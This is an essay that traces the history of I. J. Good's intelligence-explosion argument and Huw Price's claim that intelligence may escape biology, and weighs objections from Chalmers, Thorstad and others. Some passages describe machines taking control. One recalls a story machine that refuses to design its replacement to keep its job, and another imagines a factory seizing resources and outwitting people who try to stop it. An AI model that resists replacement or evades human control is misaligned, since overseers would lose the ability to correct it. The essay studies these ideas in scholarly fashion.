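# I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine and the claim that intelligence will escape biology

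## Where the two ideas came from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines become good enough to design better machines, and their intelligence rises so quickly that human intelligence falls far behind. The phrase comes from Irving John Good (1916–2009), a British statistician who broke German ciphers at Bletchley Park in the Second World War alongside Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, made the broader claim in 2012 that intelligence may come to exist outside brains, and that this would rank among the largest changes in history. An intelligence explosion would take intelligence beyond biology, but that could also happen slowly.

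### The claims and their terms

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

In a 2012 University of Cambridge feature, Price said that intelligence may well escape "the constraints of biology" within the next two centuries. He described this as one of the "major shifts" in the history of humanity, and possibly of the cosmos.

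Biological constraints are the limits that evolution, birth, body size, energy supply and nerve tissue place on brains. Intelligence escapes from biology, in Price's sense, once it exists in designed systems that are not subject to those limits. The process central to Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, which are then better at building the next ones. This process need not end in an explosion, because each round might bring a smaller gain than the last, or take longer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is a lower bar than Good's requirement that a machine beat the cleverest human at everything.

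Price did not say how large a change must be to count as a major shift, and without some measure nobody could show him right or wrong. He can reasonably be read as meaning a change comparable to the largest in the past, which three tests can help judge. The first is pace, or how much faster things change afterwards than before. The second is the medium, or what carries intelligence and how it passes from one generation to the next. Until now, nerve tissue has carried it, and genes and culture have passed it on. The third is reach, or how far the effects extend. "Cosmic" sets a very high standard for reach, since even the Industrial Revolution has barely affected anything beyond the Earth.

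### Butler, Turing and the machine successors

Good and Price both had predecessors. If one writer cites another, or knew him well, that is evidence of influence. Similarity between two texts is much weaker evidence, because people who watch machines improve may well reach the same idea independently.

Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, was a young Englishman in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" under the pen name Cellarius. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, Butler argued that machinery had developed far faster than animals or plants, and that engineers were giving it more and more power to regulate itself. He concluded that humans "are ourselves creating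 our own successors", and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat us kindly for as long as they needed us to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring, but he also imagined a time when they would have reproductive organs. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, includes a harsher passage in which Butler called for "war to the death" against machines of every sort.

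It is hard to judge how seriously Butler meant this. In a second letter, in 1865, he treated machines as extensions of the human body that could improve the species. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), they are closer to parasites, exploiting people's economic interest in making them "breed better and better". Butler later hinted that the chapters on machines were a satire on the misuse of analogy, and he assured Darwin that their target was a work of theology.

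Butler suggested that machines could be humanity's successors, with a different body and a different way of reproducing. In his account, human engineers and market pressure improve the machines, and he did not have Good's mechanism, in which a machine designs a better one. Writers of popular fiction supplied that step. Taylor and Dorin describe S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929), in which machines come to design their own offspring, and two stories by the American John W. Campbell. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines design a super-intelligent machine to repel an invasion, and it sets off further rounds of better machines. In "The Machine" (1935), a people on a distant planet build a thinking machine and give it the task of making better versions of itself.

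That is very close to Good's loop, and it came thirty years earlier. Good knew the genre. In 1965 he found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and he recalled a story in which a machine refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He named neither the story nor its writer. Campbell may have influenced him, but there is no proof.

Butler's influence on Turing, by contrast, is on record, because Turing named him. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage we should expect them "to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing thus moved Butler's idea from the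 far future of evolution to the electronic computers of his own day, and he made the overtaking quick. He did not suggest in that passage that the machines would be skilled at designing their own successors.

Good's acquaintance with Turing is well documented, but it remains open whether either got the idea from the other. The two were friends and had talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, according to Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI. After the war both received offers to join the University of Manchester, where Max Newman, their former section head, was planning a general-purpose computer. Newman was also a regular member of the panel on *The '51 Society*. Good therefore had every opportunity to learn of Turing's argument. But for the explosion itself, he cited only his own earlier work in 1965,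 the oldest item being a book review from 1951. That is also the year usually given for Turing's talk, although King's College, Cambridge, which keeps the typescripts of *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, dates them only to about 1951.

### Von Neumann and the word "singularity"

A second line of thought began with technology in general. John von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. After he died in February 1957, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* a conversation they had about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that the pace of change made it look as if "some essential singularity in the history of the race" lay ahead, after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

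In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function varies so wildly that it approaches no limit, not even infinity. The metaphor therefore suggests a breakdown of prediction more than endless growth, although later writers have used "singularity" for both.

The sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not say which of the two men used the word. He also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, when sending him a first draft of the tribute, that it was "written in haste" (Ulam, 1957). The remark does not mention intelligent machines.

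Von Neumann came nearer to Good's idea in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Muehlhauser quotes. He said that automata below a certain "critical size" can only build machines simpler than themselves. Above that size the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Muehlhauser judges that this came very close to the intelligence explosion. The ideas are similar, but von Neumann's threshold is how complicated a machine must be before it can build something more complicated. The passage does not require the machine to be intelligent or to understand what it is doing. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote in similar terms in 1952 of a machine that could copy itself, learn, and then make other machines better adapted to their surroundings.

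### Good's papers from 1959 to 1965

Good first described the intelligence explosion at any length in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in New York State on 17 December 1958, which IBM issued the following June as a report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). His subject was the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial neurons that would learn to tell shapes apart. Good credited Rosenblatt with choosing a good name, among other things, but was not very impressed with the results so far. He noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems.

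On the last page of the text, Good writes that once a machine is good enough, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", people can set it to work designing an even better one. He says an "explosion" will clearly occur at that point, machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody will need to work. In his view, whether this leads to a Utopia or the extermination of the human race will depend on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

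Good also thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", and that the transition from having no very good machines to having a great many would therefore be very short. He valued the slower work of simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. The words "critical size" and "explosion" recall von Neumann's lectures of 1949. But physicists had made both terms familiar well before 1958, and Good's report cites von Neumann for work on building reliable systems out of unreliable parts. Its reference list contains neither Turing nor Butler.

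The IBM report also corrects a common account of how the idea arose. Barrat, drawing on a 1996 interview with Good, traces it to Good's interest in neural networks, which seems right. But he says that IBM asked for an opinion on the perceptron in 1960 and that the idea originated in talks two years later, whereas Good had already delivered the idea to IBM in 1958.

Good wrote the next version for general readers. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he began by citing Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, so his debt to Turing is explicit here, if only for the possibility of thinking machines. Good proposed that engineers should first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could then probably reach that of a human baby, and with a small further increase, that of "the baby Newton and better". They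 could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". An explosive development in science would follow, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

Good explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This is a testable claim about the pace of scientific progress, not about the intelligence of the machines. His guess for the date was 1978.

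Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, he wrote, the main hope of an explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. In another note he asked why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He suggested that neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and heads as large as they can be without making the body top-heavy. Half a century later Price began from much the same observation. Price has credited Good with the idea of runaway improvement but not with this observation, and there is no sign that he took it from Good's note.

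The 1965 paper grew out of talks in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. Good finished a first draft that April and the final version in May 1964. Most of it presents a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning, which adapts the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that groups of neurons firing together embody ideas. The intelligence explosion takes up a few paragraphs near the beginning and a sentence in the conclusions.

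People nevertheless still quote the idea in the form those paragraphs gave it. Good now had a definition of the machine, and he described an explosion of intelligence itself rather than of science. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. In 1959 he had left open the choice between Utopia and extermination, but the 1965 paper begins by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. A few paragraphs later he conceded that the human race might instead become redundant.

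### Vinge's comparison with the rise of humanity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the two lines of thought together in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. The essay quotes both Ulam's recollection and Good's definition, so both clearly influenced him. Vinge wrote that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself saw the creation of superhuman intelligence as the central point. He thought Good had captured the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. This is a little unfair to Good, who had written about extermination in 1959 and redundancy in 1965.

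Vinge added that the change would be "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection does, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would, he argued, open the same kind of gap between themselves and humans.

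This was the first of these documents to compare the coming change to an event in the history of life, which makes it the nearest forerunner of Price's "major shifts". But the argument rests on a single analogy, and Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" when he tried to picture the aftermath. His singularity was also not quite an escape from biology. One of the four routes he listed was for biologists to improve the natural human intellect, and another was for people to become so closely joined to computers that the pair counts as superhuman.

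### A taxi in Copenhagen and a centre in Cambridge

Price came to the subject by chance in the summer of 2011, when he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn thought himself as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price knew of the intelligence explosion before the ride, and described it in the essay as "originally due to the statistician I J Good". Tallinn struck him because he had never met anyone who treated the danger as so pressing, let alone anyone with such a solid record in the software business.

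Huw Price was about to move to Cambridge to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He already knew Martin Rees, the cosmologist who was then master of Trinity College and who had long warned that technology, particularly biotechnology, might threaten human survival. Price introduced Rees to Jaan Tallinn, and the three set out to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They used "existential risks" to mean, roughly, catastrophic risks to the human species from its own technologies. They left out asteroids and volcanoes, which Price considered better studied and arguably less dangerous.

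Price wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn, but he saw no compelling grounds for confidence that humanity would come through the change in reasonable shape. His argument starts from the tight limits under which evolution produced the human brain and does not rest on machines designing machines. In the essay he called the escape from those limits "one of the most significant moments in our entire history" but did not mention the cosmos.

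The University of Cambridge's 2012 feature about the proposed centre put the two ideas side by side. It opens with Good and his paper, then moves forward almost fifty years to quote Price on the "major shifts". The quotation does not mention Good. The university's writer made the connection by explaining that Price was speaking about the possible impact of Good's machine, "or artificial general intelligence (AGI) as we call it today". Price himself credited Good in the essay a few months later, so the pairing is fair, though some of the details are not.

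Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, a series of technical volumes, and not in *New Scientist*, as the feature says. The source is given by Virginia Tech, which holds a reprint and where Good taught from 1967. The feature also describes the explosion as "exponential", although Good gave no growth rate in the passage that defines it. Its most consequential error is treating the ultraintelligent machine and AGI as the same thing. A machine with roughly human abilities would already fit Price's description of intelligence outside biology, but Good's definition requires much more, and his argument depends on that higher requirement.

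## Good's argument from machine design to an intelligence explosion

Good needed the higher requirement because his machine has to be a better designer than the people who built it. He made the argument in three sentences, which break down into five steps:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far outdoes every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
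3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.
5. People would then need to invent nothing more, as long as the machine was docile enough.

### What follows from the definition and what does not

Good was certain that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, but much less certain that anyone would build one. His definition of the machine could not show that it was possible. In his conclusions, which he presented as mainly his own opinions, he called it only "more probable than not" that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

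Since design is an intellectual activity, the ultraintelligent machine would be a far better designer than any human. This alone doesn't show that it could design a machine better than itself. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) filled this gap in *The Singularity* by arguing that, since humans designed the first such machine, a machine that can improve on the best human design can improve on itself.

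Even this assumes that there is room for improvement. If the first machine were already about as good as a machine can be, a better designer could only produce the same thing faster or more cheaply. The definition also compares the machine with one person at a time, whereas computers are designed by large teams with the help of a great deal of software. A machine could outperform each member of such a team without outperforming the team as a whole. Running many copies of the machine might close the gap, but would require more hardware.

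Good's argument needs a further assumption to get from better machines to an explosion, because an explosion is a long series of improvements and his definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers only the first. For a second improvement, the new machine must be better than its designer at designing machines, not just better in some other way. The same must hold in each later round.

The gains also must not shrink too quickly. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, on some agreed scale. After 49 rounds, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. If instead the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the machines never get more than about 21% above the starting point, however many rounds there are.

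Finally, the argument assumes that only intelligence is in short supply. A new design may need new chips, a new factory, more electricity or months of testing, and a cleverer designer does not automatically have any of these. Good wrote at some length about the cost of the first machine but did not discuss the cost of its successors. He also did not say how long each round of design would take, although "explosion" implies that the rounds are quick.

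Good considered whether the machine would be willing to design a better one. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its own replacement, but he saw no insuperable difficulty in this. The machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. It would then keep its job, though it would still have to want to improve.

None of these assumptions is absurd, and several may be true. But Barrat goes too far in calling the passage a "simple and elegant proof". Good's passage comes close to proving that an ultraintelligent machine would be a superb designer, but the intelligence explosion is a conjecture about what such a designer could achieve.

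### Bowden's objection and the price of the machine

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He took Bowden's remark as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

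The argument depends on this reply to connect AGI to a much more capable machine. If Good was wrong, machines could match people for a long period without far surpassing them, instead of remaining at human level only briefly before improving further.

He offered no calculation for the factor of two. Good (1962) had estimated that a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary machine baby, which suggests that he thought the range of human ability was narrow and easy to cross. He also based his estimate of the total cost on the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, as if adding components were enough to increase ability. But in the 1965 paper he noted that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, and added that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. He was presumably joking, but the comparison shows that the number of components cannot by itself determine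 ability.

Bowden's comparison has another weakness, which Good did not mention. Each new person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a computer program that has learned something can be copied. Even a machine of ordinary ability might therefore be worth its price if it were the first of many.

To decide how much it would be reasonable to spend, Good borrowed C. F. Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He called this amount, £10¹¹, one keynes. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more than Keynes, and since it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, Good thought it might not be extravagant to value it at a megakeynes, or £10¹⁷.

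Good reckoned that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron. This was about £36 billion at the exchange rate of the time ($2.80 to the pound), or about a third of a keynes (£10¹¹). He doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes (£10⁸), and thought that even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

The spending breaks even when the chance of success multiplied by the value of the machine equals the cost. For a millikeynes of spending, that chance is 10⁸ divided by 10¹⁷, or one in a billion. For the full hundred billion dollars, it is about one in three million. These chances are so small almost entirely because the machine is valued at a megakeynes, which is a guess. If the machine were worth only as much as Keynes, a millikeynes of spending would break even only at a one-in-a-thousand chance of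 success.

Whether the machine's value would be positive is even more doubtful than how large it would be. Good conceded that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might do harm instead of good. Suppose that a successful machine has a probability *q* of being worth a megakeynes, and otherwise does a megakeynes of damage. Its expected value is then (2*q* − 1) megakeynes. If *q* is 0.6, spending a millikeynes still breaks even at a one in 200 million chance of success. If *q* is 0.5, the expected value is zero and no chance of success can justify the expense. If *q* is below 0.5, a higher chance of success makes the project a worse investment. The case for building the machine therefore depends much more on whether it would be good for us than on the odds of getting it to work.

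Good gave no probability for that. Besides the possibility that people would become redundant, he raised the ethical questions of whether the machines could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle one when it became obsolete.

### "Docile enough", and the change from survival to extinction

Barrat observes that people who quote Good's argument usually leave out the condition that the machine be docile. Chalmers, for example, puts a full stop after the words about the last invention and drops the rest of the sentence.

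Good's condition that the machine be docile applies only to his claim that people need invent nothing more. An explosion could happen whether or not the machine was docile. The condition is also odd, because the machine must be docile enough to *tell us* how to control it. People would be relying on its cooperation before they had control, and they would have trouble checking the advice of a machine that far surpassed them at every intellectual task.

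The first ultraintelligent machine's successors would also have to be docile, because Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess. Chalmers's partial answer is that a machine will tend to build successors that share its values. If the first machine values scientific progress, the next probably will too. But the first machine could also pass on mistakes in its values.

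Late in life Good changed his mind about the outcome. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat, who got a copy from Good's assistant Leslie Pendleton, quotes from it. Good had opened the 1965 paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building the machine early, but he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

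By 1998 Good still expected an intelligence explosion in which machines would take over, but he now thought they would be harmful rather than beneficial. His reason was the behaviour of countries, not the design of machines. He had been more hopeful about international rivalry in 1962, when he imagined that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines might hold a summit conference by satellite and decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government.

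The pressure Good described is real enough, though his brief remark in a biographical note, which uses the word "suspects", is not a worked-out argument. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the danger of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

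### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that critics could see exactly which claim they had to deny. He distinguished three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

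1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

All three premises carry the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent an explosion as a defeater, because that would have made the conclusion nearly trivial. His version is much slower than the word "explosion" suggests, because by "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after", within decades.

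He had two arguments for expecting AI at all. The first was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster.

Getting from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent either. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. An extendible method supports the step to AI+ better than Good's "double the cost" does, because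 it does not rely on a particular price.

The move from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop, and it rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence, or at least the right kind of increases, always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so can its successor. This rules out the shrinking gains that would stop the machines 21% above their starting point.

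Chalmers pointed out that the thesis need only hold for one type of system, and only for as many rounds as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also admitted that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence, because it can succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

Good regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious threat to the loop of machines designing better machines, but he thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide not to build such machines, or prevent others from doing so, and the machines might see that creating successors was not in their own interest. He added that a large gain in speed would produce some of the effects of an explosion even if the gains in intelligence were limited.

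### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may approach the human level. But Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the claim that machine intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude beyond the average human's. He considers this so implausible at the outset that only very strong evidence could make it credible. Fast growth often stops. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing on the same curve, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

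That is a fair warning about extrapolation, but Good's claim is weaker than the one Thorstad rejects. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he notes that most authors have something faster in mind. A thousandfold rise in twenty years would still leave human intelligence far behind, and Good concluded no more than that. The initial implausibility counts most heavily against an explosion that takes days or months.

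Thorstad's best evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Computer chips are more relevant to Good's argument. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a pattern known as Moore's law, but research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen over the same period. Thorstad argues that the decline comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so machines would face it too.

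He is probably right about that. But chip makers did keep up the doubling by putting far more people and money into research, and in Good's loop the research itself produces more researchers. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the available research effort grows faster than the effort required. Suppose each improvement took twice as much work as the last. The rounds would get shorter if each generation of machines tripled the effective research effort, but longer if it raised the effort by only half. As Thorstad acknowledges, some of the models that predict an explosion already include diminishing returns. His evidence makes Good's "unquestionably" untenable, but it doesn't rule out an explosion.

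Bottlenecks are a separate problem, because the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If nine-tenths of the work could be done instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as ever, the whole would be only ten times faster. Thorstad says that nobody will make mining, power generation or factory construction thousands of times more efficient overnight. He also mentions the heat from chips and the size of transistors, which are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

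Chalmers agreed that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he thought that foreseeable supplies of energy would last for many generations of machines, and that the machines would probably find more. A designer might also find a way around the slow step. Neither reply helps much if the explosion has to happen in a week, since someone still has to build the factory, but both are more persuasive if each stage can take decades, as Chalmers allowed.

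Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

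Whether growth counts as "linear", as Thorstad describes it, depends largely on the choice of scale. The Elo ratings that measure strength at chess are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 to about a hundred to one. A steady rise in points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Claims that favour an explosion depend on scale in the same way. It is more informative to ask what a machine at each level can do, and in particular how much sooner it can produce the next one.

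Thorstad's most damaging objections are to the evidence for proportionality. Chalmers had suggested that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries remained to be made, so it cannot show that gains will persist over many rounds. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

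Chalmers could answer the second difficulty by dropping general intelligence and speaking only of design ability, since his thesis covers "increases of a certain sort", a phrase that Thorstad's quotation omits. But Thorstad also anticipated this reply. The example would then have to show that a better designer produced a machine that was itself better at designing, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. The Turing example is therefore no evidence for the proportionality thesis, though the thesis may still be true.

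### Intelligence as a property of groups

Good and Thorstad both wrote about the intelligence of individual machines. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three members of a Google research team, rejected that starting point in their *Science* article *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They called the picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argued that intelligence has many dimensions and arises from relations between different minds, so it is not a single quantity that a machine can have more of than a person. On this view, even human intelligence is largely collective. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

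They also drew on experiments with reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other researchers had earlier studied two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found that the models did not improve simply by reasoning for longer. Their written reasoning resembled an argument between several people who question and correct one another, and accuracy improved when the researchers strengthened this pattern. Models rewarded only for correct answers spontaneously developed more of it. Evans and colleagues concluded that progress will come from richer societies of humans and AI agents, and that intelligence will grow "like a city".

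In 2010 the software engineer Ramez Naam made a related point, which Vinding takes up in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam argued that superhuman intelligences already exist as organisations. Intel's engineers used computers to design faster chips, which gave them better computers for designing the next ones. The company was improving the tools it used to improve itself, yet it did not pull far ahead of the rest of the world, and its growth slowed. Vinding adds that even a million times as many programmers would soon have to wait for hardware and energy.

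The Intel case shows that a feedback loop is not enough for an explosion. But the loop always passed through human engineers, and a faster chip did not make them think faster or increase their number. The case is therefore weaker as a test of Good's claim, which is about what happens when that limit is removed.

Chalmers showed that the argument for an intelligence explosion does not have to assume that intelligence is one thing. It can instead use any ability that people can compare between systems, such as programming. If we can create systems that program better than we do, and each gain in programming ability brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create better programmers, then programming ability will explode, absent defeaters. Any other ability that rises with it will explode too. It is an open question how many others would, but Chalmers thought scientific ability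 was a more likely candidate than happiness.

In this version, the system could be a single mind, a company, or ten thousand agents that divide up the work. With a group, the loop would run if the group could design a more capable group. The experiments on reasoning models favour groups over single machines less clearly than they might seem to, because a single machine can have the benefits of a group if one model can carry on the whole debate by itself.

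Evans and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion "is already here", but they use the term broadly enough to include the effects of language, writing and bureaucracy, which took centuries or millennia and involved no machine designing a better one. They disagree with Good mainly about the role of people. He expected human intelligence to fall far behind, while they write that "humans remain in the loop". They support this mainly with the history of earlier societies, in which only humans could design anything. That history would be a poor guide if AI agents learned to design better societies of agents by themselves.

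## Price's argument that machines can pass the limits of biology

In his 2013 essay, Price leaves Good's explosion aside and builds his case on the human brain and the conditions that produced it.

### Three propositions and a mountain

Price treats human intelligence as evolution's solution to a design problem with tight limits. The brain had to fit through a birth canal, survive the knocks that come with moving around, and run on about 1,000 calories a day by his estimate. That estimate is too high, since the usual figure of 20 watts comes to about 400. Mutation and selection also had to produce the brain from existing animals within some tens of millions of years.

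He then observes that this endowment has stayed almost the same for many thousands of years. He compares it to Mount Fuji, which towers over the land around it. The mountain's height stands for the level of human intelligence, and its shape stands for the kind. Humans have lived on this one peak for hundreds of generations. Its height lets them dominate other species, and its shape is part of their sense of who they are. Technology may now alter the mountain or raise new ones, which could be higher and "of shapes we cannot presently imagine".

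Price sums up the argument in three propositions:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are highly contingent, a product of biological constraints and accidents.
2. This intelligence is nevertheless essential to us. It is more or less who we are, and it accounts for our success.
3. Technology is likely to give us the means to bypass the constraints, either by altering our own minds or by building machines with comparable capabilities.

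The first proposition is hard to dispute. Childbirth doesn't limit the size of a computer, and a power station can supply far more energy than a stomach can. But removing a limit improves performance only if that limit was holding performance down, and Price concedes that biology, despite its constraints, may have reached "some sort of fundamental maximum". In *Living with artificial intelligence*, he and Vold later made the bolder suggestion that the physical limits of thought may lie as far beyond the brain as the Webb Space Telescope's vision is beyond the human eye's. This is a guess, because although astronomers can say exactly how much more light a telescope gathers than an eye does, there is no agreed measure of how much better than a brain a thinking device could be.

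### Escape without an explosion

Suppose that no machine ever becomes good at designing machines, so human engineers do all the work. Each generation of machines is slightly better than the last, and it takes two hundred years to match the human brain and another hundred to pass it. Intelligence would then have escaped from biology as Price describes, without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's diminishing returns and bottlenecks would delay this outcome, but they would prevent it only if progress stopped for good below the human level.

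Price does think Good's loop could matter. He and Vold wrote that once machines are better than us at designing smarter machines, progress towards the physical limits "could accelerate". The loop would then affect when intelligence escapes biology and how much warning people get. A slow escape would still give intelligence a new medium, but it would be a weaker candidate for a major shift because it would do badly on the test of pace.

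In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation some years after the Cambridge feature, Price made an even weaker claim. He explained the escape as sharing the planet with a lot of non-biological "stuff" that is, in many dimensions, as smart as we are. He said that most people in the field expected AGI, but that we might instead get many specialised machines that together do the things people do with general intelligence. This makes his prediction more likely to be right, but less dramatic. A world full of narrow machines under human direction would hardly count as a turning point in cosmic history, because that would require machines that rival humans at whatever made humans dominant.

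### Control of the environment, and the gorillas

Price expected his third proposition to meet the most resistance. Some critics pointed to AI's poor record up to 2013, some to a fundamental difference between minds and computers, and others complained that nobody knows what intelligence is. He answered the last group as a pragmatist: "Don't think about what intelligence is, think about what it does." In his view, humans stand out because they control their environment much better than any other species. The question is then whether machines might one day control it even better.

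Price gives the same answer to the claim that humans and machines differ fundamentally. Skidelsky (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence replace us?*, for example, divides a human being into spare parts, which are replaceable, and the mind, once called the soul, which is not. Even if that is right and computers never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, Price asks why they would need such gifts to control the Earth more effectively than we do. He imagines an automated furniture factory that discovers it can raise its output enormously by taking over resources that people need to survive. Such a factory would be dangerous even though nobody expects it to do philosophy.

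This is a good reply to anyone who takes comfort in the uniqueness of human inner life. It is less convincing to someone who doubts that a machine could get so far without a broad understanding of the world, because the factory would have to outwit people trying to stop it, and the example assumes that it can.

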